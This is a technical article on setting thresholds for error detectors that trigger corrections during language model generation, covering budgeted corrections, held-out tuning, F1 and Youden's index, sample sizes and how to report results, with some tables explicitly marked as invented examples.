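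They also lowered the original detector's threshold to 0.6 on MBPP, using the larger model. Accuracy didn't change at one or two tokens per pass, and rose by 0.6 and 0.4 points at three and four. Those gains are only three and two more problems out of 500, which could be chance. The number of passes rose by 1% to 6%. The small effect makes sense, because a lower threshold changes nothing in a round where two tokens already score above 0.75. Setting aside six recent positions instead of four changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points. The researchers reported no threshold above 0.75, so it's unclear whether a stricter one would be better.

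BackPlay limits the rate of correction rather than the total. It can remask up to two tokens in each round of four passes, so an answer that takes 160 passes could use about 80 corrections. Weak flags in one round can't use up the next round's allowance, but unused corrections don't carry over. The limit also means that an answer of fixed length should need at most a third more passes, because four passes at two tokens each fill eight positions and remasking can undo only two. The measured increase on GSM8K was 40%, so longer answers probably account for some of it.

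A left-to-right system could copy this design by dividing ten corrections among ten stretches of text. But if it waits until the end of each stretch to compare scores, correcting an early step means discarding or rechecking everything written after it. A diffusion model can revise one token and leave its neighbours in place. When going back would require a lot of rework, a left-to-right system needs a rule for deciding at each step whether to make a correction.

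### A threshold that falls as the text runs out

Suppose one correction remains. The system should use it now if the gain from correcting the current step exceeds the expected gain from keeping it for later. We can calculate the value of keeping it by working backwards from the end of the generation.

Suppose the gain at each step is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. At the last step, keeping the correction is worth nothing, so any positive gain justifies using it. One step earlier, keeping it is worth 0.5, the average gain at the last step, so the threshold is 0.5.

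In general, let v be the threshold at the next step. With probability v, the next gain falls below v, and the system keeps a correction worth v. Otherwise, it uses the correction for an average gain of (1 + v)/2. The value of keeping the correction now, which is also the current threshold, is therefore

v × v + (1 − v) × (1 + v)/2 = (1 + v²)/2

Goldenshluger, Malinovsky and Zeevi (2019), in *A Unified Approach for Solving Sequential Selection Problems*, give the rule for any distribution of gains and trace the uniform case to Moser in 1956.

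The last column of the next table gives each threshold as a probability of error, p, for the earlier free intervention, which has a repair rate of 0.6 and a damage rate of 0.1. The expected gain from this intervention is 0.7p − 0.1, which is at most 0.6, so the conversion assumes gains are spread evenly between 0 and 0.6.

| Chances still to come | Gain needed, on a scale from 0 to 1 | Probability of error needed |
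|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.14 |

The same rule sets a threshold of 0.88 early in the text and lowers it to the break-even probability of 0.14 at the end, when the system has nothing left to save the correction for. The value of saving a correction raises the threshold, as it does when a batch of answers shares a limited number of corrections, but within one generation that value changes at every step.

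How much does moving the threshold add? For one correction and eleven chances, again with gains between 0 and 1, the average gains are:

| Rule | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Correct the first step with any positive gain | 0.50 |
| Fixed threshold of 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Best fixed threshold, 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Moving threshold | 0.87 |
| Choose the best step in hindsight | 0.92 |

Most of the improvement comes from not using the correction at the first opportunity. A fixed threshold of 0.86 is right for the first opportunity but too strict for later ones, and it leaves the correction unused in 19% of texts. The best fixed threshold performs within 4% of the moving threshold.

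### Several corrections

Derman, Lieberman and Ross solved the general problem in 1972, in *A Sequential Stochastic Assignment Problem*. Jobs arrive one at a time, and a manager must assign each to one of the remaining workers before seeing the next. The value of an assignment is the job's size multiplied by the worker's ability. The best rule divides job sizes into ranges, one per remaining worker, and gives larger jobs to more able workers. In our case, the steps are jobs, the k corrections are workers with an ability of 1, and decisions to leave a step alone are workers with an ability of 0.

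Let T(m, k) be the threshold when m chances are still to come after the current one and k corrections remain. It equals the value that the last of the k corrections would add if the system kept all of them. Goldenshluger and colleagues' statement of the theorem then becomes

T(m + 1, k) = average of the next gain, after limiting it to the range from T(m, k) to T(m, k − 1)

Limiting means that a gain below the range counts as the lower end and a gain above it counts as the upper end. To see why this works, compare a system that has k corrections with one that has k − 1:

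- If the next gain is below the range, neither system uses a correction, and the additional one keeps its value of T(m, k).
- If the gain is within the range, only the system with k corrections acts, so the additional one is worth that gain.
- If the gain is above the range, both act, and the additional correction is worth T(m, k − 1) afterwards.

The calculation starts with T(m, k) = 0 whenever the corrections outnumber the chances still to come. T(m, 0) has no upper limit, since a system without corrections can't act. Negative gains count as zero, because the system can always leave a step alone. For gains spread evenly between 0 and 1, the thresholds are:

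| Chances still to come | One correction left | Two left | Three left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With two corrections left and five chances to come, the system should make a correction if the gain is above 0.63. If it makes one, the threshold for the next step rises to 0.74, since only one correction remains. Otherwise, the threshold falls to 0.58. A program can calculate the whole table before generation starts and then look up one number at each step.

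When there are many steps and many corrections, the moving threshold starts close to an ordinary budget threshold. *Phase transition in a sequential assignment problem on graphs* (2015) cites a proof of this by Albright and Derman. For example, if a system may correct 100 of 1,000 steps, the threshold starts near the 90th percentile of the gains, which is the cutoff a team would get by sorting the gains and taking the top 10%.

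A fixed threshold can then capture nearly all of the possible gain. Suppose that, in a text of 1,000 steps, each step has a 1% chance of offering a gain of 0.5 and a 5% chance of offering a gain of 0.1, and the cap is ten corrections. Correcting every step with a positive gain reaches the cap after about 167 steps, for a total gain of 1.7. Correcting only the steps that offer 0.5 yields about 4.4. Choosing corrections with perfect hindsight would yield 4.5, so a moving threshold could add no more than about 0.1. A fixed threshold and a counter are enough here, perhaps with a lower threshold near the end to use any remaining corrections.

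### Where the calculation can go wrong

The 1972 solution assumes that gains are independent, that their distribution and the number of remaining chances are known, and that the size of each gain is known when it appears. Each of these assumptions fails to some degree in language models.

Flags often come in clusters because one mistake raises several scores. Counting each flag as a separate chance to make a correction overstates how many chances are still to come, which makes the threshold too strict. A simple remedy is to treat a run of neighbouring flags as one chance. *Optimal Policies for the Sequential Stochastic Threshold Assignment Problem* (2018) cites extensions of the theory to random deadlines and to job values that depend on a hidden, changing state.

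The gains are only estimates. If the detector overestimates the chance of error in early steps, the system will use its corrections too soon, even with a perfect table of thresholds. When a correction regenerates everything after the flagged step, it also replaces the later steps that the system was saving its other corrections for, and the new steps may be better.

Goldenshluger and colleagues prove that when the text's length is unknown, the system can plan for the longest possible text, as long as it multiplies the gain at each step by the chance that the text gets that far. Suppose one more step would offer an average gain of 0.5, but there is only a 60% chance that the text reaches it. Keeping a correction for that step is then worth 0.3, so the current threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.3.

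Their proof requires the length to be independent of the gains. In Ettifouri and colleagues' tests without corrections, the compressed model's wrong answers averaged 1,286 tokens and its correct ones 828. A text still going after 1,000 tokens is therefore more likely than usual to need help, and a system that ignored this would save too few corrections for long texts.

### Whether early corrections are worth more

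In the examples so far, corrections at early and late steps have the same range of gains. But an early mistake can spoil more of the text, so correcting it should be more valuable.

Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, studied answers made of many small units, such as the entries of a matrix, each with one correct value. Models that had made no errors so far usually kept getting units right. When 15% of the earlier units were wrong, only about half of the later ones were right. Harder problems could produce the same pattern even if earlier errors didn't cause later ones, so the researchers also edited the earlier units directly.

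In one experiment, researchers had a model replace each letter of a DNA sequence with its partner. The correct value of one unit doesn't depend on the others, so an edit can't change what the model should write next. They made correct units wrong or wrong units correct, then had the model rewrite a later unit. Wrong units made later mistakes more likely. Accuracy over the whole preceding text mattered about twice as much as accuracy in the last ten units, so an early error keeps raising the risk of mistakes long after it occurs. Length had a smaller, separate effect, 95% of which had appeared by about the 67th unit.

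This favours early repairs, but it also makes early damage worse. Amit and colleagues found that spoiling correct units did more harm than fixing wrong ones did good. The value of a repair, V, and the loss from damage, L, in the break-even formula are both larger near the start. With R = 0.6, D = 0.1 and an intervention cost of 0.3, tripling V and L lowers the break-even from 0.57 to 0.29, because the intervention cost matters less. Without an intervention cost, tripling both leaves the break-even at 0.14, but tripling V and multiplying L by five raises it to 0.22.

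A cap on corrections strengthens the case for correcting early. With one correction left and five later chances to use it, the threshold was 0.78. If later repairs are worth only half as much as one made now, saving the correction is also worth half as much, so the threshold falls to 0.39.

*Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* gives the best evidence for using corrections early. At each position, its system scores how much the small and large models disagree about how to continue. If the score is high enough, the large model writes one token and the small model resumes. The threshold is set to select the top 3% or 5% of scores on 500 held-out problems. The score must also stand out from the average over the previous 64 tokens, which prevents one difficult passage from triggering a long series of takeovers.

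The largest disagreements were most common about 5% of the way through an answer, and by 20% they were barely more common than if they had been spread evenly. Many fell on words that set the direction of the solution, such as "let" or "however". The next table shows the small model's results on six mathematics benchmarks, with eight attempts per problem.

| Tokens from the large model | Share of tokens | Average accuracy | At least one correct attempt in eight |
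|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 13.0% | 36.0% |
| Random positions | 25% | 26.4% | 55.2% |
| The start of the answer | 25% | 25.7% | 58.4% |
| Positions of high disagreement | about 4% | 29.1% | 61.4% |

Handing over the first quarter of the answer did worse than handing over about 4% of tokens, chosen by their scores. A rule that uses the whole cap at the start would lose most of this advantage.

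The same experiments show why a quantile can't replace a cap. Settings meant to select 3% and 5% of tokens seem to have produced takeovers at about 4% and 13% of tokens. The researchers had set the quantile on grade-school problems without takeovers, then used it on harder problems with takeovers. A system with a hard limit also needs a counter, and it might reach the limit well before the end of the generation.

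A small number of takeovers could also reduce average accuracy. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, taking over about 6% of tokens lowered it from 75.4% to 72.0%, although it raised the share of problems with at least one correct attempt. Taking over about 16% raised average accuracy to 88.9%.

Counting takeovers also understates the computation, because the large model must run at every position to produce the disagreement score. A version that needed less computation used the small model's own uncertainty instead. It called the large model for about 8% of tokens and solved 87.2% of problems at least once in eight attempts, compared with 87.3% for the large model alone, but its average accuracy was 65.8%, compared with the large model's 78.1%.

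Vasudev and colleagues, by contrast, advise against intervening in an agent's first steps. The type of intervention probably explains much of the difference. A large model supplying one token at a difficult choice is likely to improve it, while a rollback or a warning can disrupt a sound plan without offering a better one. If an intervention has a repair rate of 0.15 and a damage rate of 0.5, its break-even probability of failure is 0.77, even when the intervention is free. Raising V and L by the same factor near the start doesn't lower that figure. Few first steps give good evidence of a 77% chance of failure, so a system with scores calibrated for early steps would usually withhold corrections there without a separate rule.

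## Tune the threshold on held-out data

Thresholds calculated from break-even probabilities, budgets, false-alarm limits or caps all depend on estimates, so the next step is to run the system on problems with known answers.

1. Divide the labelled problems into three parts, with everything from one problem in the same part.
2. Train the detector on the first part.
3. On the second part, calibrate the scores and choose a few candidate thresholds around the calculated one. Run the whole system at each candidate, and once with no interventions.
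4. Choose a threshold from those results and fix it.
5. Run the third part once at that threshold and once with no interventions, and compare the two.

### Keep each problem in one part

Steps from the same problem share wording, numbers and often a mistake. If some are in the training data and others in the test data, the detector can score well by recognising the problem rather than the error.

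In *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) measured this effect with phone sensor data from 30 people doing six activities. When they split the records randomly between training and test sets, a classifier misidentified about 2% of activities, even with data from only two people. When they tested it on people missing from the training data, the error rate was 27% with data from two people and 7% to 9% with data from 30.

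A leak can also make a detector look worse than it is. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes a dataset of near-identical pairs with opposite labels. With a random split, which often put one member of a pair in the training set and the other in the test set, a probe's accuracy was 24%, well below chance. Keeping both members in the same set raised it to 56%. Datasets that pair each correct step with a corrupted copy carry the same risk.

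The number of tasks also limits how much we can learn from the data. Vasudev and colleagues split their data by task, with 158 tasks for training, 19 for validation and 21 for testing, so their critic's test AUROC of 0.94 is based on 1,372 steps from just 21 tasks.

A team with too few problems to split into three parts can use nested cross-validation. It holds out one group of problems, trains the detector and chooses every setting on the rest, tests on the held-out group, then repeats this for each group. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) uses this method for a probe that predicts whether a model's code will pass its tests, and reports an AUROC of 0.881. Each round may choose different settings, so the result measures the performance of the whole procedure.

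The final test must be run only once. *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* points out that every attempt on a test set uses some of the set's information. If a team lowers the threshold because it dislikes the test result and then tests again, it has turned its test set into a second tuning set.

### Run the whole system at each candidate

Recorded answers with labels show which steps a threshold would flag, but not what happens after an intervention. The text written after a correction may contain new errors, raise more flags or use up the cap. The detector also has to score this text, which may be unlike anything in its training data.

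Recall on recorded answers also doesn't show which errors the system can repair. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) restarted wrong solutions from many points to see whether the model could still reach the right answer. With an 8-billion-parameter model and a cut-off of 0.5, their probe missed 47% of the wrong solutions that stayed recoverable throughout. It missed 81% of those in which one step ended any realistic chance of recovery, and a similar share of those on problems the model could hardly ever solve. A second probe, trained differently on the same internal activity, missed more of the first group than the second. Two detectors with the same overall recall could therefore lead to very different numbers of repairs.

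Full runs use a lot of computation, but many are unnecessary. Since corrections don't affect the text before the first flag, one recorded run shows where every candidate threshold would first intervene. If a threshold never flags a problem, its recorded answer can be reused. If it flags 20% of 600 problems, only 120 need a new run, and each can start from the first flag. Reusing the recorded text also removes random differences between runs that are unrelated to the threshold.

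### What common criteria choose

Teams often skip the full runs and choose the threshold that maximises a standard score on the labels. AUROC can't be used for this because it doesn't depend on the threshold.

**F1** combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean. In counts, it is

F1 = 2 × wrong items flagged / (all items flagged + all wrong items)

Consider flagging one more item that is wrong with probability p. On average, this adds 2p to the top of the fraction and 1 to the bottom. The fraction rises only if 2p is greater than its current value, so the item is worth flagging when

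p > F1 / 2

With calibrated scores, the best threshold for F1 is half the highest F1 the detector can reach. Since F1 is at most 1, this threshold is never above 0.5. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved this result in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, and *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) gives a short derivation using calculus.

This rule sets a lower threshold for a worse detector. If a detector is uninformative and gives every item the base rate of 2%, its best F1 is about 0.039. The threshold is half that, just under 0.02, so the system flags everything. Lipton and colleagues saw this effect when they assigned 26,853 subject labels to medical articles and weighted each label's F1 equally. Their classifier had almost no ability to predict some rare labels, so the best thresholds for those labels were tiny, and it assigned several of them, including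 "Platypus", to more than a third of the articles.

An error detector with a low F1 can still lead to useful corrections. *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction* (Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates, 2026) compared two detectors of mistakes in 18,500 animal photo classifications.

| Detector | F1 | Precision | Recall implied | False alarms implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence in the top answer | 0.61 | 51% | 76% | about 3,100 |
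| Trained detector | 0.39 | 62% | 28% | about 750 |

The correction system used the trained detector, together with a second classifier that looked for confusions between cats and dogs, and gained 143 correct answers overall. It wasn't run with the other detector, so it's unclear which detector would have gained more.

**Youden's index** is recall minus the false-positive rate. Suppose a share b of N items is wrong. Flagging an item with probability of error p raises expected recall by p / (b × N) and the expected false-positive rate by (1 − p) / ((1 − b) × N). The first is larger when

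p > b

Youden's index puts the threshold at the base rate. If 2% of steps are wrong, the detector flags any step with more than a 2% chance of error, which weights a missed error 49 times as heavily as a false alarm. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) shows that the index weights the two mistakes equally only when half the cases are positive, although Youden's original article presented equal weighting as a general property.

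Maximizing the index can also return the default threshold of 0.5 without anyone noticing. The index depends only on recall and the false-positive rate, so the raw score that maximizes it is the same however common errors are. For a detector calibrated on data in which half the examples are errors, that score is 0.5. When only 2% of steps are wrong, a score of 0.5 from this detector means just a 2% chance of error.

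The next table compares the criteria on 1,000 steps, 20 of them wrong, using the earlier bell-curve detector with an AUROC of 0.98 and calibrated scores. The last two columns give the net gain in repairs for the free and expensive versions of the intervention with R = 0.6 and D = 0.1.

| Criterion | Threshold | Wrong steps flagged | Correct steps flagged | Gain, free | Gain, c = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
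| Youden's index | 0.02 | 18.7 | 65.5 | 4.7 | −20.6 |
| Break-even, free | 0.14 | 15.8 | 13.6 | 8.1 | −0.7 |
| F1 | 0.35 | 13.2 | 4.7 | 7.4 | 2.1 |
| Break-even, c = 0.3 | 0.57 | 10.9 | 1.9 | 6.3 | 2.5 |

Maximizing F1 gives a threshold of 0.35 regardless of what the intervention does. This threshold does fairly well in both cases only because it happens to fall between the two break-even probabilities.

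F1 is reasonable for comparing detectors of rare errors before anyone has decided what a flag will trigger, although reporting precision and recall separately gives more information. Youden's index suits a first screen in which a flag leads only to a low-cost, harmless check. Smits gives the example of a screening test after which people who test positive see a doctor. A team that has measured R, D and c needs neither criterion.

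### A probe set by Youden's index

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, used Youden's index to set the threshold for real interventions. They gave small language models multi-step arithmetic problems and replaced the answer to an earlier step with a wrong one. A linear probe then predicted from the model's internal activity whether the text contained a planted error. Its AUROC was above 0.98 in all five set-ups. Keeping all versions of a problem in the same data split changed the AUROC by at most 0.003, so leakage didn't explain the result.

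To choose the threshold, they scored each example with a probe that hadn't been trained on it. For one model, Youden's index gave a threshold of 0.595. Their "conservative" threshold, the 99th percentile of scores on clean text, was slightly lower, at 0.584. When the scores of clean and corrupted text barely overlap, the "conservative" threshold can be the lower of the two and so allow more interventions.

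The system could intervene up to three times per problem. Goel and colleagues tried three interventions with Qwen2.5-3B on 65 problems with planted errors:

- **Reprompt** adds an instruction to check the work.
- **Replace prior** regenerates the previous step.
- **Branch and pick** samples several versions of the current step and keeps the one with the lowest error score.

The counts below add up their results for five types of error. The intervals are approximate.

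| Intervention | Wrong answers fixed | Correct answers broken | Change in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reprompt | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Replace prior | 21 | 16 | +7.7 points | −11 to +26 |
| Branch and pick | 4 | 1 | +4.6 points | −2 to +11 |

None of the three clearly improved accuracy. Replacing the prior step had the largest net gain, but it broke three answers for every four it fixed. Branch and pick broke few answers, and on Llama-3.1-8B it fixed four and broke none. This is weak evidence, because if fixes and breaks were equally likely, all four changes would go the same way one time in eight. Branch and pick also increased computation roughly tenfold.

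The threshold, chosen with Youden's index, separated corrupted text from clean text well. But targeting the interventions required separating problems the model would get wrong from those it would get right despite the planted error. The probe's AUROC on that task was between 0.47 and 0.53, about the same as guessing, so no threshold on its score could direct interventions to the problems that needed them.

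After the system replaced the prior step, the probe fired on 32% to 39% of the corrupted problems, down from nearly all of them, without a matching rise in accuracy. A team tuning its system to reduce flags would have counted this as a success. Because all 65 problems contained planted errors, the experiment doesn't show how much damage false alarms would do on clean text.

### How many problems the tuning needs

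By the exact binomial bound from earlier, 300 correct runs without a false alarm show only that the true false-alarm rate is probably below 1%. Showing that it is probably below 0.1% takes about 3,000 such runs.

In *FEND*, Kumar, Agrawal and Sachdeva (2026) declined to report a limit their data couldn't support. Their system detects whether a person or a machine has answered a phone call, and a false alarm means treating a live person as a machine. They set thresholds for a synthetic-speech detector on one group of calls and applied them unchanged to 1,324 human recordings from other calls.

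| False-alarm budget | Rate on test recordings | False alarms | Synthetic speech detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.06% | 14 | 0% |
| 2% | 1.74% | 23 | 0% |
| 5% | 3.25% | 43 | 0.4% |

A budget of 0.5% would have allowed about six false alarms. Six false alarms are consistent with a true rate from about 0.2% to 1%, so the test couldn't have distinguished a 0.5% threshold from a 1% one. The threshold would have been even less certain, since only the fourth-highest score among 881 training recordings would have set it. The table also shows why a team should check detection at the strict settings it plans to use. This detector caught almost nothing at any of the three budgets, despite an AUROC of 0.62.

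Measuring a change in accuracy can take even more data. With paired runs, the number of problems needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real gain is roughly

7.8 × (share of answers that change) / (net gain)²

If interventions change whether 10% of answers are correct, for a net gain of three points, detecting that gain takes about 870 problems. Distinguishing two thresholds that differ on 5% of answers and by one point in accuracy takes about 3,900. Most tuning sets are therefore large enough to identify a clearly bad threshold but too small to rank several good ones.

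### The best result in a sweep is too good

The threshold that scores best in a comparison usually owes part of its score to luck, which doesn't carry over to new problems. Lipton and colleagues call this a winner's curse and find that F1 is particularly prone to it.

Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, using data from 44,503 people, about 10% of whom had major depression. The best cut-off by Youden's index was 8 in the full data. The researchers then drew 1,000 random samples at each of several sizes and chose the best cut-off in each sample.

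| People in each sample | Range of chosen cut-offs | Samples that chose 8 | Recall overstated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 to 21 | 17% | 6.4 points |
| 1,000 | 5 to 11 | 33% | 1.8 points |

When the cut-off was fixed at 8 instead of chosen for each sample, average recall was within a point of the true value. The exaggeration came from choosing the cut-off and measuring its accuracy on the same people. A sample of 100 contained only about ten people with depression. Similarly, 500 steps with a 2% error rate are a small sample because they contain only about ten errors.

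Testing more thresholds also inflates the best one's apparent gain. If ten thresholds have no effect on average accuracy, and each is tested on 500 problems with 10% of answers changing, the best will appear to gain about 2.2 points, assuming independent results. With five thresholds, it will appear to gain about 1.6. Neighbouring thresholds flag many of the same steps, so the real exaggeration is usually smaller, but a finer grid still increases the chance of a lucky result without adding data.

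A grid of five or six thresholds is usually enough. Spacing them by the share of items they flag, such as 20%, 10%, 5%, 2% and 1%, works better than spacing them by raw score, because nearly all the useful thresholds may lie between 0.9 and 1. These are invented results for 600 tuning problems:

| Threshold | Interventions per problem | Fixed | Broken | Net gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
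| 0.50 | 1.9 | 47 | 45 | 0.3 points | −2.8 to 3.5 |
| 0.60 | 1.4 | 49 | 25 | 4.0 points | 1.2 to 6.8 |
| 0.70 | 1.0 | 37 | 24 | 2.2 points | −0.4 to 4.7 |
| 0.80 | 0.7 | 34 | 15 | 3.2 points | 0.9 to 5.4 |
| 0.90 | 0.4 | 29 | 10 | 3.2 points | 1.1 to 5.2 |
| 0.95 | 0.2 | 24 | 6 | 3.0 points | 1.2 to 4.8 |

A threshold of 0.90 is a better choice than 0.60, even though 0.60 has the highest gain. The gain is much lower at the thresholds on either side of 0.60, and a small change in the detector's scores could move the system towards either of them. From 0.80 to 0.95, the gain hardly changes, and 0.90 is in the middle of that range. It yields five fewer correct answers than 0.60, a difference that may be luck, and uses less than a third as many interventions. If the flat region had been at low thresholds, a low threshold would have been better by the same reasoning.

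Published results differ in how much accuracy depends on the threshold. Liu and colleagues found that accuracy barely changed when they lowered their threshold from 0.75 to 0.6, while Vasudev and colleagues' results on 100 tasks rose and fell by several points between neighbouring settings. Results from a whole sweep can support a claim better than the best setting alone. *Remask, Don't Replace* (2026) varies both the threshold and the correction budget on all 1,319 GSM8K problems. At every setting, with a detector based on low token probability, blanking suspect tokens beat the older method of overwriting them directly, so the gain didn't depend on picking a favourable setting.

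The intervals in the invented sweep come from the paired counts. For F answers fixed and B broken among n problems, the net gain is (F − B) / n, and its standard error is approximately

√(F + B − (F − B)² / n) / n

At 0.90, this gives a gain of 3.2 points, plus or minus about 2.0. Pairing helps because problems with the same result in both runs add no noise. Treating the runs as separate samples, with accuracy around 70%, would give a margin of about 5 points, which is larger than the gain. When each problem has several runs, resampling whole problems, as in the pilot, is safer than using the formula.

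Even these intervals are too optimistic for a threshold chosen from the same table, so the third part of the data is necessary. Before using that part, the team should decide how large a gain would justify the system. Subhnil and colleagues required in advance that their probe beat the best method without internal activity by 0.05 in AUROC. The probe scored 0.81 at detecting wrong answers, against 0.77 or 0.78 for a classifier using simple text features. The advantage was statistically clear but too small to meet their standard.

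Suppose the threshold of 0.90 fixes 26 answers and breaks 12 among 600 new problems. The gain is 2.3 percentage points, with an interval from 0.3 to 4.3. This estimate is lower than the 3.2 points from tuning, but more reliable. If the interval had included zero, the team would need more problems before claiming any gain, and trying 0.80 on the same test set wouldn't count as more evidence.

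## Report the threshold and check it in use

A gain in accuracy doesn't by itself show that a threshold is well placed, because the gain could come from a few accurate corrections, many poor ones, or simply the extra attempts. A reader needs enough figures to tell which.

Medicine has a checklist for a similar purpose. Researchers following EQUATOR Network's *The STARD reporting guideline for writing diagnostic accuracy study articles* (2015) should state a test's cut-off, the reason for it, and whether they fixed it in advance. They should also include a table of test results against true conditions and uncertainty intervals for the accuracy figures. Sounderajah, Guni and Liu (2025) extend the checklist to tests that use AI in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. An error detector also triggers corrections, so its report has to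 cover those too.

### A model report

All figures in this example are invented. The system scores every step of an answer and regenerates everything from the first flagged step on, at most once per answer. The test set has 1,000 answers with 20 steps each. The step counts come from a run with corrections switched off. The repair and damage rates are measured on final answers.

| What to report | Example | Why a reader needs it |
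|---|---|---|
| Threshold and how the team chose it | 0.90, from five candidates on 600 tuning problems, fixed before the test | A threshold chosen on the test set exaggerates the gain |
| Base rate | 400 of 20,000 steps wrong (2%), 300 of 1,000 answers wrong (30%) | It affects precision and limits the possible gain |
| Share flagged | 300 steps (1.5%), in 220 answers (22%) | It shows how often the system acts, if at all |
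| Precision | 200 of 300 flagged steps (67%), 170 of 220 flagged answers (77%) | It shows how many corrections go to real errors |
| Repair rate | 51 of 170 (30%) | Detecting an error doesn't fix it |
| Damage rate | 5 of 50 (10%) | Accuracy alone hides the answers that corrections spoil |
| Corrections used | 220 of 250 allowed | It shows whether the budget or the threshold was the tighter limit |
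| Total computation | 1.13 times plain decoding | The same computation might do more good elsewhere |
| Accuracy without corrections | 70.0% | This is the starting point for the gain |
| Accuracy with the detector | 74.6%, a gain of 4.6 points (3.2 to 6.0) | This is the main result |
| Accuracy with 220 random corrections | 70.5%, a gain of 0.5 points (−0.7 to 1.7) | It separates good targeting from the benefit of extra attempts |

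A reader can check these figures against one another:

- The detector found 200 of the 400 wrong steps, so its recall is 50%. Precision should equal the base rate times recall, divided by the share flagged: 2% × 50% / 1.5% = 67%.
- With one correction per answer, 220 flagged answers mean 220 corrections.
- The 100 false alarms on steps can affect at most 100 correct answers. They affected 50 of the 700, a generation-level false-alarm rate of 7% if those 700 answers contain no wrong steps.
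- Fixing 51 answers and breaking 5 gives a net gain of 46 in 1,000, which takes accuracy from 70.0% to 74.6%.
- A random set of 220 answers should contain about 66 wrong ones and 154 correct ones. At the same repair and damage rates, corrections would fix about 20 and break about 15, which matches the random result.
- If a correction regenerates half an answer on average, 220 corrections add 11% to the computation. Running the detector accounts for the other 2%.

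The fourth check would have exposed the problem in Vasudev and colleagues' pooled counts, which implied gains that their success rates didn't show.

### A gate that never fired

*Consistency Is Not Correction* (Sethi, 2026) shows how much a reader can miss when a report omits the share of answers flagged. The study tested three systems that replace a language model's answer when a confidence score is too low. Two compute the score by rewording the question three times and counting how often the model repeats its answer. The third chooses between that score and agreement among repeated samples.

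On 60 GSM8K problems, all three systems scored 95.0%, compared with 93.3% for the model alone. The difference was one problem, on which the model gave different answers even to identical requests. None of the three systems had replaced any answers, so the higher score is not evidence that they helped.

On 60 household tasks in a text simulator, the three systems intervened in 1.3% to 4.3% of decisions and gained two or three tasks each, using 19 to 25 model calls per task. Sampling several actions and taking a vote gained four tasks with 14 calls per task. Every task that the three systems recovered was also recovered by some form of voting, so these results are not evidence that the confidence scores helped.

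Sethi recommends publishing the intervention rate and counting the model's initial errors before running an experiment. In a separate experiment on the same kind of scores, the model got only four of 60 GSM8K answers wrong, so even a perfect system could have fixed only four. A standard paired test needs at least six changes, all in the same direction, to reach p < 0.05. Four corrections and no new errors would give p = 0.125, so the experiment could not have shown a significant gain.

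With 60 problems, a true gain of five points, with no correct answers made wrong, would reach significance only 7.9% of the time. Raising that to 80% requires 157 problems, almost exactly the number given by the sample-size formula in the previous section. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, proposes reporting the number of problems tested divided by the number needed, which here is 60/157, or 0.38.

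Testing a real detector takes more problems because it misses some errors and fails to repair others. The system in the model report flags 57% of wrong answers and repairs 30% of those, so it fixes about 17% of all errors. The test also has to be larger when the underlying model makes fewer errors. If the model fails as rarely as Sethi's did, the test needs about 700 problems for an 80% chance of a significant result, even if corrections do no damage.

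### Corrections at the wrong moment

As with BackPlay, a fair random control has to make as many corrections as the detector. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) does this by shuffling the detector's decisions among prompts.

*Outcome Monitors* (2026) uses a stricter control. Its system warns an agent when a tool returns a faulty result without an error message. In the control, the same warning arrives with the next result that looks sound. The table shows how many of 57 workflows two models completed.

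| Warning | Flash model | Pro model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 14 |
| At the detected fault | 16 | 17 |
| At the next sound result | 17 | 15 |
| Constant | 20 | 26 |

The badly timed warnings did about as well as the detector's, and constant warnings did best, partly because the detector was silent in nine workflows. Without the control, the gains of four and three workflows would have seemed to come from the detector. The badly timed warnings still came soon after a real fault, so the experiment shows that exact timing added little, but it doesn't show that warnings at random moments would work.

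Timing matters more in other tasks. In *Uncertainty-Aware Sequential Decision Rules for Event-Triggered LLM Invocation in Streaming Systems* (2026), which used simulated engine data, random and periodic calls to a language model detected almost nothing with a 5% budget. The best learned trigger missed 3.2% of problems while calling the model 8.9% of the time.

As in the pilot, a second run without corrections shows how much results vary by chance. In *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, three runs of an unmodified robot policy from the same starting point gave different results in 39% to 60% of cases.

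### Label some of the steps that nobody flagged

Once the system is in use, reviewers tend to label the steps it flags. Their labels measure precision but not how many errors the detector misses. A team that sees only flagged steps could raise the threshold, see precision improve, and not notice that most errors now get through.

Labelling a random sample of unflagged steps as well gives an estimate of recall. In the model report, 200 of the 19,700 unflagged steps are wrong, or about 1%. A sample of 1,000 would contain about ten errors, enough to estimate only that the detector missed between roughly 95 and 360 errors and that recall is between 36% and 68%. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) calculates that 100 labelled true cases are enough to measure a recall of 85% to within about 8.5 points. If 2% of steps are wrong, finding 100 errors means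 labelling about 5,000 random steps.

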